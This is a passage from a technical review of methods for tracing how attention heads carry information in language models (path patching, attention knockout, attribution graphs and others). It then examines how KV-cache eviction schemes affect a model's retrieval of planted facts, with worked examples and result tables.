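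They also point out that the maximum flow is often not unique. The maximum flow from "Answer:" to all three tokens together is 1, but the share that goes to "4729" can be anything from 0.2 to 0.55. The 0.25 that passes through the full stop, for instance, can end at either token. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that selects a single solution, and prove that the resulting scores satisfy standard fairness conditions for dividing credit. That solution may still not describe the model correctly. They designed and tested the method for text classifiers that attend in both directions, not for models that generate text.

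### A large weight can move little information

Head 2b gives "4729" seven times the weight that head 2a does, but delivers less of the number (1.4 units against 2.0). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a read by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream,

$$\left\| \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j \right\|$$

This is essentially the quantity that Devoto and colleagues later used to decide which cache entries to keep.

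In BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, Kobayashi and colleagues found that commas, full stops and a special separator token behave much like attention sinks: they receive large attention weights but have short vectors. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to retrieve.

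Vector length is a better guide than attention weight, but it measures only how much a head writes, so a long vector could carry information about the sentence's grammar and none about the number. The full stop in the example holds the copy that matters most, but a researcher could also easily dismiss it as one of BERT's empty punctuation marks.

### Tracing contributions backwards

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract a route from a single run of the model, starting from the output. At each point, the residual stream is a sum of vectors, one for every read by every head plus what was there before. The algorithm works as follows:

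1. Start at the final vector of the position that produces the answer.
2. Score each vector $z$ in the sum $y$ by how close it is to the whole, using $\max(\|y\|_1 - \|z-y\|_1,\, 0)$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Divide by the total so that the scores sum to 1.
3. Discard connections whose share is below a threshold $\tau$.
4. Repeat from every position that a remaining connection leads to, until reaching the input.

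In the example, with $\tau = 0.2$, the algorithm keeps head 2a's read of the full stop, which has a share of 0.53. At the full stop, head 1a's read of "4729" has a share of 1, so the algorithm keeps it too. It therefore recovers the main route, from "4729" to the full stop to "Answer:".

The same threshold removes the direct route because its two reads, 0.16 through head 2a and 0.11 through head 2b, each fall below 0.2. Their combined share is 0.28, so adding the heads together before applying the threshold would have kept the route. Ferrando and Voita noticed no significant difference between adding first and applying the threshold first, but their experiments used much lower thresholds, such as 0.03. When many heads each carry a little of the evidence, the order could affect whether a route appears.

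They compared their results with circuits, sets of components that other researchers had found by patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The routes contained most of the heads in that circuit. They also contained several heads that were active for nearly every prompt, even prompts with three different names, where there was no repeated name to exclude. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated patching method had taken 8 minutes.

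The score in step 2 is zero for any vector that points against the sum, so the route can omit a head that suppresses a wrong answer. The score also doesn't account for which token the model is predicting. A head that contributes a lot to the final vector may have little effect on the choice between 4729 and another number.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, address both problems with a method called UNPACK. It starts with how much each component raises or lowers the score of the chosen token, and passes this credit backwards. Credit can be negative. When it reaches an attention head, UNPACK first divides it among the tokens the head read, according to what each supplied. It then splits each token's share into three:

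- The value branch leads to the components that wrote the content the head copied.
- The key branch leads to the components that made the token attractive to the head.
- The query branch leads to the components that determined what the head was looking for.

In the example, head 2a receives 8.6 units of credit, 6.4 of them through the full stop. Each branch gets 2.13 of those 6.4 units. The value branch leads to head 1a, which wrote the number at the full stop. The key branch might lead to another component that had labelled the full stop as the end of a code. Information Flow Routes would not show that component unless it also contributed content.

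The equal split is a convention. UNPACK doesn't measure whether the content or the choice of token mattered more for a particular prompt, so readers can't infer this from the sizes of the three branches.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the method's connection scores predict the damage from removing a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later feed-forward layers. They measured damage as how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, using five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers.

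These correlations are high, but each covers only about five components, which Chen and colleagues picked to span the range of scores. Components with very different scores are easier to rank than similar ones. The removals also cut a component's influence on all later attention at once, so they validate its total influence rather than the strength of a single connection.

A second test checked whether UNPACK could tell the branches apart. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that some heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK ranked these suppressing heads first on the query branch and found them in every case. On the key branch, their median rank was 10, and UNPACK found them in only 48% of cases.

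The ranking left out first-layer heads because they received a lot of credit whatever the prompt. When Chen and colleagues switched to prompts in which no name repeats, components from the known circuit appeared much less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They compare the first layer to a constant that the model adds every time. A component can contribute a lot to an answer without being specific to the task, and a calculation based on one run can't distinguish task-specific contributions from general ones.

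### Blocking attention between two positions

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout. The researchers choose a reading position and a source position, then run the model with the attention score between them set to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers. This sets the attention weight to zero in those layers, and the researchers measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

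They applied this to sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer (Apple) the model learned in training. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation in question (here, ownership) before it receives information about the subject.

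Of these interventions, knockout is the closest to eviction, because both rescale the head's remaining weights to sum to 1. But knockout blocks only one pair of positions. If we stop "Answer:" from reading "4729" in both layers of the example, 7.64 of the 12.18 units still arrive, because the full stop has its own copy and passes it on. To test whether the model needs the original token at all, we would have to stop every later position from reading it.

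The rescaling can also mislead. If we stop "Answer:" from attending to the full stop in layer 2, head 2a loses the 0.8 weight it had there, and its weights on the other two tokens rise from 0.1 to 0.5 each. The head now takes far more directly from "4729", so the number signal rises from 12.18 to 14.78. Someone who saw no drop might conclude that the full stop was irrelevant, although it had been supplying over half of the signal.

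### Path patching

Path patching tests a chosen connection between components, by replacing what travels along it with what would have travelled along it for a different prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes the procedure for a sending head and one or more receivers. To test the connection from head 1a at the full stop to head 2a at "Answer:", one would:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, with 4729, and on an alternative, with 8316, and save the activations.
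2. Run the original prompt again with head 1a's output at the full stop taken from the alternative. Keep all other heads at their original outputs, let the feed-forward layers recompute, and save what head 2a would now produce.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with head 2a's output set to the saved value, and see how the answer changes.

Suppose we score the answer by the signal for 4729 minus the signal for 8316. The original run scores 12.18 and the alternative −12.18. Patching this path replaces 6.4 units of signal for 4729 with 6.4 units for 8316, which lowers the score to −0.62. The path therefore accounts for 12.80 of the 24.36-point difference between the runs, or 53%.

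Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, and all others receive the alternative prompt. To do this they treat the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. If the hypothesis is complete, the output should stay the same. Their measure of success is

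$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the listed paths keep the original input}}{\text{average change when no path does}}$$

They used it to test the standard account of induction, in which one head marks each token with the token before it and a later head uses the mark to find what to copy. In a two-layer model with no feed-forward parts, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads did. Adding paths on which first-layer heads read the relevant token itself raised the figure to 48.6%. About half of the effect still came from other paths, even though the model was very small and induction is the best-understood route.

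The results of path patching also depend on the alternative prompt. If we change only the number, any component that marks the full stop as the end of a code does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if head 2a needs it to find the full stop. To detect that component, we would need an alternative prompt in which the number is something else, such as a year, instead of a code. Ferrando and Voita found a real example in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year. Their method showed no important difference between the two prompts when the alternative prompt's starting year ended in 01, as in the original study, but showed one when it ended in 00.

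### Freezing the other components

Step 2 of path patching keeps the other heads frozen, which removes every route that passes through an intermediate head. Suppose we replace the whole output of head 1a and look at the final vector at "Answer:". If the second-layer heads stay frozen, the signal for 4729 loses only the 2 units that head 1a wrote there directly, or 16% of its original 12.18. If we let those heads respond, the signal drops to 1.70, a loss of 86%, because they now read altered vectors at "4729" and the full stop.

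Both figures are correct. The smaller is the head's direct effect, and the larger is its total effect. A small effect measured with the other heads frozen doesn't show that the model could do without the head. But when the other heads are free to respond, they may also compensate for the damage, which hides what the head had been doing.

The direction of the swap also matters. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, insert activations from a correct run into a corrupted one to test whether a component is sufficient, and do the reverse to test whether it is necessary. In the example, head 2a would score 71% on both tests. If two heads could each deliver the answer alone, each would be sufficient but neither would be necessary.

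In models solving logic problems step by step, Nguyen and colleagues found that about 3% of heads, acting where the model chooses its next step, could restore most of the correct behaviour, and that corrupting these heads largely removed it. The heads that read the relevant facts and rules were in earlier layers, and the effect was spread over more heads. If this holds generally, models may have more parallel routes for reading from the context than for making the decisions that depend on it.

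### A route with four stages

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used path patching to trace a longer route. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes (for example, the peach is in Box 1), describe changes to them, and end with "Box 1 contains the". Working backwards from the answer in CodeLlama-13B, they found four groups of heads, which the table lists in the order information travels through them.

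| Group | Where the heads act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | the earlier mention of the box number | the phrase describing the contents | the object's position, to group C |
| C | the box number in the question | the earlier mention of that number | the position, to group B |
| B | the last token | the box number in the question | the position, to group A |
| A | the last token, in later layers | the object | the object itself, to the output |

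The first three groups carry the object's position. Only group A reads "peach" and copies it, using the position it has received. An attention graph could show all of these connections, but not that they carry different information.

Suppose eviction removes cache entries after the model has read the context but before it sees the question. Group D has already finished its step by then, but group C still has to read the earlier "1" from its own KV heads, and group A still has to read "peach" from its own. If the "1" is gone from group C's cache, the model loses the position, even if every head keeps "peach" and GER is zero. Tang and colleagues didn't delete cache entries, so this is a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

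They also compared objects mentioned in the opening description with objects that a later sentence puts in a box. A good number of the heads in groups A and B were the same in both cases, but few of those in groups C and D were. Yet when they swapped the groups, group D's role was the most similar across the two cases. A list of heads from one kind of sentence may therefore miss the early part of the route for another kind, even where the mechanism is the same.

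Their score for a head is the change in the answer's log-probability divided by its original log-probability. Halving a probability of 0.99 gives a score of about 69, while halving a probability of 0.5 gives 1, so an average over prompts could mainly reflect the prompts on which the model was most confident.

Path patching worked much less well for sentences that remove an object, because the model has to leave the object out and so there is no signal to trace from it to the output. Tang and colleagues instead trained probes to detect a "removed" tag, then erased what the probes had found. Erasing it at the object's token made the model list the object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag evidently applies to the object whichever box the sentence names. They confirmed this with prompts that remove the hat from Box 0 when it is actually in Box 3. In 84% of such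 tests, CodeLlama-13B no longer listed the object in its actual box.

### Explaining where a head looks

Most of the methods above take the attention weights as given. If a model outputs the wrong code because a head attended to the wrong token, these methods can show which token the head attended to but not why.

Attribution graphs have the same gap. Their nodes are features, directions in a model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", and their edges show how strongly one feature influences another. Anthropic's original version held the attention weights fixed so that these influences would simply add up. Kamath and colleagues added the missing part. Queries and keys both come from residual streams, which one can write as sums of features, so an attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

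$$\text{score}(t,j) \propto \sum_a \sum_b f_a(t)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, f_b(j)$$

where $f_a(t)$ are the features at the reading position and $f_b(j)$ those at the position it reads. The largest terms show which pairs attracted the head. The sum also contains bias terms and an error for whatever the features fail to capture. To show what the head then did, they record how much each head contributes to every edge of the graph. They place features at every layer so that no edge spans a chain of several heads.

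In one prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another set did when it did not. They had expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare it. Injecting "red" and suppressing "yellow" in these heads' input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The features flowing from "banana" were much the same for either colour, so a graph without the heads would not have shown how the model decided.

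The scores don't fully explain the weights, because a head's weight on one token also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens by hand but have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

In a large model, the researchers had to alter the inputs of roughly 3% to 10% of heads to stop the model from copying the name in the prompt about Aunt Sally. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating.

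*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of attention without training a separate set of features. Its method, ACC++, takes the matrix that compares queries with keys, splits it into separate directions, and treats what each earlier component writes along each direction as a possible signal. It estimates how much each signal raises an attention weight, then removes signals from the calculation, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the connections, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them. The full trace needs only one run of the model.

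For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the resulting graphs had 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. An automated procedure found a short description that fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The graphs showed that one head can do the same job in response to different signals. A name-copying head in GPT-2 received a signal that meant roughly "second item in a pair" when the name to be repeated came second in the opening clause, but relied on more general cues about repetition when the name came first.

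ACC++ traces why a head attended to a token, but not what the head copied from it. In the example, it would include head 1a only if 1a's output at the full stop also helped cause head 2a to attend there. If a different component did that, the graph could explain the attention correctly and still omit the head that carried the number. ACC++ also stops at feed-forward layers, so it doesn't trace what caused their signals. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to divide the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts, and likewise explains attention scores.

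### Heads on narrow tasks and on ordinary text

Nearly all of these studies describe what a head does on one kind of prompt. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and found that these narrow descriptions were often incomplete. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, known for measuring line width, also linked the two tokens that make up a year and the separate parts of long words. Among years, it responded strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986.

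The head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions also had a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, though Luger and colleagues don't have a description precise enough to test. A needle test could also give such a head too narrow a label, and an engineer who protected its cache only for "retrieval" would not know what else the head needed.

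In 98% of 185 artificial sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, a third head attended from the country to the city that did not belong. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, although the word alone would make it an obvious token to evict. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

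Single heads may also be the wrong unit to study. In preliminary experiments reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce the output of an attention layer. When each feature could use only one head, two to four times as many active features were usually needed for the same accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. If so, disabling one head removes only part of each of several behaviours.

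| Method | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | the combined attention weight over all paths | what the heads copy |
| Attention flow | the most that the weights, as capacities, would let through | whether the model uses that capacity |
| Length of the weighted vector | how much a head writes after reading a token | what the written vector means |
| Information Flow Routes | which reads make up most of each vector | suppression, or the effect on a particular answer |
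| UNPACK | credit for the answer by query, key and value | whether the model needs a component |
| Attention knockout | the effect of blocking reads between two positions | whether a copy arrives by way of another token |
| Path patching | the effect of a chosen path when the prompt changes | components that act the same for both prompts |
| Query-key attribution | which pairs of features raise an attention score | competition between tokens, except by hand |
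| ACC++ | which signals a head's attention depends on | what the head copies |
| HeadVis | what a head does across ordinary text | how much a given answer depends on the head |

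## How many heads must keep a copy, and whether they lose it together

If a model uses several heads together to read a fact, it may be unable to write "4729" when only one head keeps a copy. Wang and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B by choosing which KV heads kept a planted fact. They also logged which tokens each head lost under several eviction methods. These logs can be used to check whether heads lose their copies independently, as the bound on spare routes assumes.

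### Keeping a planted fact in chosen heads

Each test text was model-written reasoning about mathematics problems, with one inserted line stating a fact, such as "Let zq = 4729". A question about the value of zq came 1,536 tokens later, with 15 cache evictions in between. The researchers exempted the fact's tokens from eviction in chosen heads and deleted them from every other head at the first opportunity. Eviction was random for all other tokens. The researchers scripted the whole text and fed it in token by token, so the model could not restate the fact.

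They used two measures, on the same 250 to 500 texts in every condition. Retrieval is the share of texts for which the model reproduces the value exactly. Recall is finer. If $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct value in text $i$,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \left(\log P_i - \log P_i^{\text{deleted}}\right)}{\sum_i \left(\log P_i^{\text{kept}} - \log P_i^{\text{deleted}}\right)}$$

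where "kept" and "deleted" refer to runs in which every head or no head held the fact. The average log-probability was −0.19 with the fact in every head and −13.59 with it in none, so a condition that averages −3.41 has a recall of 0.76.

| Heads that keep the fact | Cache entries per token | Value retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 36 | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 36 | 1% |
| Those two together | 72 | 60% |
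| Three heads | 108 | 83% |
| All eight | 288 | 99% |

In the middle column, "one head" almost certainly means the head with a given number in every layer. Qwen3-4B has 288 KV heads, eight in each of its 36 layers, yet keeping the fact in "all eight" gave the same 99% as keeping it everywhere. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 3 of layer 10 has no special connection to head 3 of layer 20. The best "single head" was therefore a set of 36 separate cache entries per token, and keeping the fact only there still failed 97% of the time.

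If the two best heads worked as independent chances to find the value, together they would succeed about 4% of the time, but the measured rate is 60%. Scoring explains some of the difference, because an answer with only three of the four digits right counts as wrong. If the four digits are equally hard and independent, the single-head results correspond to getting each digit right 42% and 32% of the time. If either head could supply a digit alone, the pair would get each digit right 60% of the time and all four right 13% of the time. That 13% is still far below the measured 60% for all four digits, so the heads' contributions must add up to something that neither supplies alone, much like the 8.44 and 3.0 in the early worked example.

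This contradicts the literal claim that one surviving route is enough. When one head in every layer keeps the fact, the GER is zero whether one counts heads within a layer or across the whole model, yet the model almost always fails. Raising the threshold $\varepsilon$ for what counts as a route doesn't help much. If one head's attention is strong enough to count, the model should have succeeded with that head alone, and if it is too weak, two such heads still provide no route. The exception would be two heads that read different digits. A graph whose connections are either present or absent can't represent two weak signals that work together.

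Wang and colleagues also planted two facts, both necessary for the answer, and kept each in a different head. Recall was 0.10 with only one fact present, 0.16 with only the other, and 0.31 with both. The separate values sum to 0.26, so the contributions are close to additive on this finer measure. I suspect that most of the large jump in retrieval reflects a roughly additive signal crossing the point at which the right digits outscore the others, but the two tests aren't similar enough to prove it.

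Another test distributed the fact's tokens across heads so that no head held two consecutive tokens. Retrieval was 33%, compared with 39% when the same amount of memory held the sentence intact, and recall barely changed (0.75 against 0.76). So no single head needs the whole fact. This supports counting each answer token separately, as GER does, regardless of whether a head also holds its neighbours.

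All these results come from one model and one kind of fact. The single-head figures of 3% and 1% are also close to zero, where retrieval is nearly the same for a weak head as for a useless one.

### The number of heads matters less than which heads

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, studied the same question without deleting anything. In the models they tested, a selector chooses which blocks of the context each head reads at each step. This saves time but sometimes leaves out the block with the answer. Zhang and Chen restored full access to a few heads and measured how much accuracy returned on multi-key retrieval, a needle test whose surrounding text consists entirely of similar needles.

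To choose the heads, they fed the model the correct answer and gradually blended each head's output from its sparse version to its full-attention version. They calculated how much each head contributed to the resulting gain in the answer's log-probability. They then restored full attention to the heads, starting with the highest-ranked, until 90% of the gap on calibration prompts was closed. The table gives accuracy on separate test prompts.

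| Model and selector | Heads restored | Selector everywhere | Chosen heads restored | Same number of random heads | Full attention everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SeerAttention-R | 9 of 288 | 16.6 | 87.8 | 17.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 31.4 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, SeerAttention-R | 5 of 320 | 54.5 | 96.9 | 54.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 50.5 | 94.4 |

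The last row counts query heads instead of KV heads and uses an easier task with a single needle.

In Qwen3-4B, the model from the planted-fact experiment, nine KV heads account for most of the loss, while nine random ones make almost no difference. The effect is more extreme in MiniCPM4.1-8B. With 64,000-token prompts, restoring access to the evidence for three of its 64 KV heads raised accuracy from 54.1% to 97.5%. Restoring it for the other 61 instead raised accuracy only to 61.8%.

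This may explain the planted-fact results. If about nine KV heads in Qwen3-4B do most of the retrieval and are scattered over the eight head numbers, keeping a fact under one number would preserve it in about one of the nine. But the nine are only the heads whose selector failures hurt the answer. Other heads may be just as necessary but missing from the list because their selectors already found the needle.

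The MoBA row shows that this pattern does not always hold. MoBA's selector scores long chunks by their average key, and the damage is spread over hundreds of heads. Even a random set of heads, if large enough, recovers a good deal of the loss.

### A passcode with surviving copies that the model cannot retrieve

Wang and colleagues ran the planted-fact experiment to explain the success of Random Attention, an eviction method that seems too simple to work. It keeps every prompt token and evicts other tokens at random, without scoring them, using a separate draw for each KV head. On mathematics problems from the MATH500 benchmark, at roughly fourfold compression, Qwen3-4B got 87.4% right with Random Attention, 86.4% with TriAttention, the strongest competitor, and 93.9% with the full cache. Over 20 comparisons across four models, the difference between Random Attention and TriAttention ranged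 from −2.8 to +2.9 points and averaged zero. Random Attention was also 32% to 43% faster in a serving test because it skips the scoring.

Random eviction should have trouble with a fact that appears only once, outside the prompt, and is needed much later. To test this, the researchers announced a passcode 57 evictions before asking for it, and let each method's own rule determine what to keep.

| Method | What it tends to keep | Passcode reproduced | Average log-probability |
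|---|---|---|---|
| Random Attention | a random sample in each head | 0.0% | −18.35 |
| SnapKV | tokens that recent queries attended to | 0.4% | −11.11 |
| TriAttention | tokens with high predicted future attention | 1.6% | −11.11 |
| VaSE | tokens with extreme values, plus a random sample weighted by recent attention | 34.4% | −3.88 |
| R-KV | tokens with recent attention whose keys are unlike other keys | 83.6% | −0.71 |

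R-KV probably does well with the passcode because it differs from the reasoning around it, so the passcode's keys stand out. That has little to do with overall performance, since R-KV scored below Random Attention on most of the reasoning tasks.

One might assume that Random Attention failed because the passcode had vanished from the cache, but it almost certainly had not. In the planted-fact experiment, which included a distance of 57 evictions among its settings, each eviction keeps 1,024 of every 1,088 entries. If the passcode test used the same model and cache size, one copy of a token survives with probability

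$$\left(\frac{1024}{1088}\right)^{57} \approx 0.032$$

Protecting a short prompt would slightly lower each copy's chance of survival, to about 0.03. With 288 copies, roughly nine should survive, and the chance that none does is $(1-0.032)^{288}$, or about 1 in 10,000. For practical purposes, every token of the passcode was still somewhere in the cache in every trial, but the model never reproduced the passcode.

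GER here depends heavily on whether we count heads across the whole model or within a layer. Across the whole model, it is practically zero. Within a layer, a token disappears from all eight heads with probability $(1-0.032)^8 \approx 0.77$, so the average layer has lost about three quarters of the passcode. The within-layer GER at least indicates a serious failure.

The result looks unsurprising given the nine heads that Zhang and Chen found in the same model. A given token has a 0.25 probability of surviving in at least one of those heads, and the probability that four tokens each survive in at least one is 0.004. The planted-fact experiment also suggests that one useful copy would not be enough.

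### Whether heads lose the same tokens

The passcode calculation could treat copies as independent because Random Attention makes a separate random draw for each head. Most methods score tokens instead, and if heads give tokens similar scores, those heads will delete the same tokens.

Wang and colleagues logged what each method kept while Qwen3-4B solved MATH500 problems. For tokens that the model had processed between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens earlier, they report the share $p$ that an average head still held and the share $U$ that at least one head still held. If eight heads in a layer lost tokens independently, $U$ would be $1-(1-p)^8$. (The measured values must refer to heads within a layer. Counted over all 288 heads, Random Attention's $U$ would be practically 1.)

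One can also ask how many independent heads would produce the measured $U$. Solving $U = 1-(1-p)^n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-U)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Method | Share held by one head, $p$ | Share held by any head, if independent | Share held by any head, measured | Effective number of independent heads, $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Attention | 0.188 | 0.811 | 0.776 | 7.2 |
| VaSE | 0.086 | 0.513 | 0.368 | 5.1 |
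| TriAttention | 0.127 | 0.663 | 0.199 | 1.6 |
| One random draw shared by all heads | 0.161 | 0.754 | 0.161 | 1.0 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages; Wang and colleagues do not report it. Random Attention is a check on the calculation because its heads are independent by design, so its value should be 8. It falls short mainly because $p$ is an average over tokens of different ages. Older tokens have been through more evictions, and averaging over unequal chances of survival lowers the share of tokens that survive in at least one head. If survival falls exponentially over this age range, the expected share is about 0.79 instead of 0.811. The calculation therefore understates independence slightly, but far too little to explain TriAttention's 1.6.

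TriAttention's heads each hold more of these tokens than VaSE's do, but together they hold only about half as many distinct ones. This overlap matters a lot for the bound on spare routes. At $p = 0.1$, the probability that at least one head keeps a token is 0.57 for eight independent heads, but only 0.16 for heads that behave like 1.6 independent ones.

Heads also tend to lose the same prompt tokens when a method leaves the prompt unprotected. In four combinations of model and task, an average SnapKV head kept between 11% and 22% of the prompt's tokens. Even at 11%, eight independent heads would together have kept 61% of the tokens, but the measured share was never above 42%. VaSE's heads each kept at least 20%, so independent heads would together have kept at least 83%, but the measured share was at most 70%.

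Overlap is not always harmful. Memory is limited, so spreading copies over more tokens leaves fewer copies of each, and the planted-fact experiment shows that a few copies may be of little use. If a fact is a single token and each copy has a 0.032 chance of surviving, independent draws leave about nine scattered copies, which seem to be useless. If every head in the model shared one draw, the fact would vanish 97% of the time, but in the other 3% all 288 copies would survive and the model could almost certainly read it. At such severe compression, a shared draw is slightly better than independent draws, which leave too few copies. On MATH500 the choice hardly affects accuracy, because the reasoning restates the information that later steps depend on.

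### Losses shared across layers

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that GER rises sharply near 90% compression, and the explanation again depends on which heads they counted. Independent losses could explain the rise if they counted heads within a single layer, but if they counted all 256 KV heads of Llama-3 8B, any visible GER means that the losses are strongly correlated. A GER of 0.3, for example, would require the 256 heads to behave like about 11 independent ones, since $0.9^{11.4} \approx 0.3$. Such correlation would include the case where every head is less likely to keep answer tokens than other tokens.

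Losses are sometimes this strongly correlated across heads. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* introduces a method called K-VEC and reports the loss of coverage for four methods, counting a token as covered if any head in any layer retains it.

| Entries evicted | Coverage lost with PyramidKV | With SnapKV | With Ada-KV and SnapKV | With K-VEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
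| 25% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 16.5% | 8.6% |

The paper's main model, Llama-3.1 8B, has 256 KV heads. At 90% eviction with SnapKV, these heads completely lose as many tokens as about 16 independent heads would. In the top row, where only a quarter of the entries are evicted, 2.5% of tokens are gone from all 256 heads. This would almost never happen if the heads lost tokens independently, so some tokens evidently get low scores in every head.

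SnapKV's scoring method explains part of this. It ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last few positions of the prompt, and in the examples shown, text near the end scores higher across heads and layers. In one multiple-choice question, the correct answer was the first option, and few layers retained it.

However, the numbers cover all tokens, including many that no answer needs. Losing a fifth of a document's tokens may be harmless if no answer needs them. So these results show that a high model-wide GER is possible, but they don't show that it occurred in the experiment with the hallucination jump.

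### Making heads keep different tokens

K-VEC tries to reduce the overlap without spending more memory, using two changes to SnapKV. In each layer it takes the three heads whose scores vary least from token to token and rescores them using the last 32 positions instead of 16. These heads have weak preferences, so changing what they keep should do little harm. It also raises the score of important tokens that earlier layers have mostly dropped:

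$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \lambda \cdot I_t \left(1 - \frac{n_t}{\ell+1}\right)$$

Here $I_t$ is the strongest attention that token $t$ gets from any head, averaged over recent positions, and $n_t$ is the number of earlier layers that kept it. If two of the eight earlier layers kept the token, then $\ell = 8$ and the bonus is $7/9$ of $\lambda I_t$. A quarter of each head's budget is reserved for the tokens with the highest original scores, so the bonus can't displace them.

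On 16 datasets from the LongBench collection, with Llama-3.1 8B, the averages were:

| Entries per head | Best earlier method | K-VEC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.96 | 44.57 | 1.61 |
| 256 | 45.44 | 46.70 | 1.26 |
| 512 | 47.15 | 48.12 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 48.16 | 48.92 | 0.76 |

The full cache scores 49.20. The gain is largest where memory is tightest, as one would expect if overlap is the problem, but it is uneven across datasets. At 128 entries, the score on Qasper, a dataset of questions about scientific papers, rose by 10.35 points, from 25.61 to 35.96. Qasper alone accounts for about 40% of the average gain, which falls to about 1.0 without it.

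The gains also don't show that coverage is the cause, because a head that considers a larger number of recent positions may instead score tokens more accurately. On Qasper, K-VEC scored 25.54 with neither change and 35.96 with both, so the changes do matter. But widening the window from 16 to 20 positions gave 31.58, which is worse than leaving the heads unchanged (34.61). If a wider window helped by adding variety, a slightly wider one should not hurt this much.

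A cleaner comparison would hold the scores fixed and change only how much the heads overlap. Without that comparison, the best evidence is that coverage and performance rise together. On Qasper with 512 entries per head, K-VEC, which makes heads keep different tokens, covered 94.5% of tokens and scored 42.81, while SnapKV covered 86.6% and scored 40.01. On needle tests, HeadKV, which gives more memory to important heads, matched K-VEC at 98.2, while SnapKV scored 87.4.

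The paper also offers a theoretical argument that low coverage must hurt. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the output, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of $C$ distinct tokens that survive. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the output depends on the input. If the input can affect the output only through the surviving tokens, then $I(X;Y)$ cannot be greater than $I(\mathcal{T};X)$, the information those tokens carry. The argument then assumes that

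$$I(\mathcal{T};X) \le \alpha \log C$$

for some constant $\alpha$. If lower information means a higher minimum error, lower coverage does too.

The paper does not derive the logarithm. Its reason for using one is that extra tokens add less and less information, which is often true of prose, but a list of random digits carries twice as much information when it is twice as long. With one surviving token, $\log C$ is zero, so the bound implies that a single "yes" or "no" carries no information. The paper also assumes that every token contributes equally and that contributions add up, which would make the limit proportional to $C$, not $\log C$.

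Even if one accepts the formula, it predicts very little. In a text of 10,000 tokens, raising coverage from 86.6% to 94.5% raises $\log C$ by about 1%, while the Qasper score rose by 7%. A higher limit on information also doesn't guarantee that the model uses more of it. In the planted-fact experiment, retrieval was 3% with one head number and 99% with all eight, although the fact had full coverage in both cases.

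### Models in which all heads share one selection

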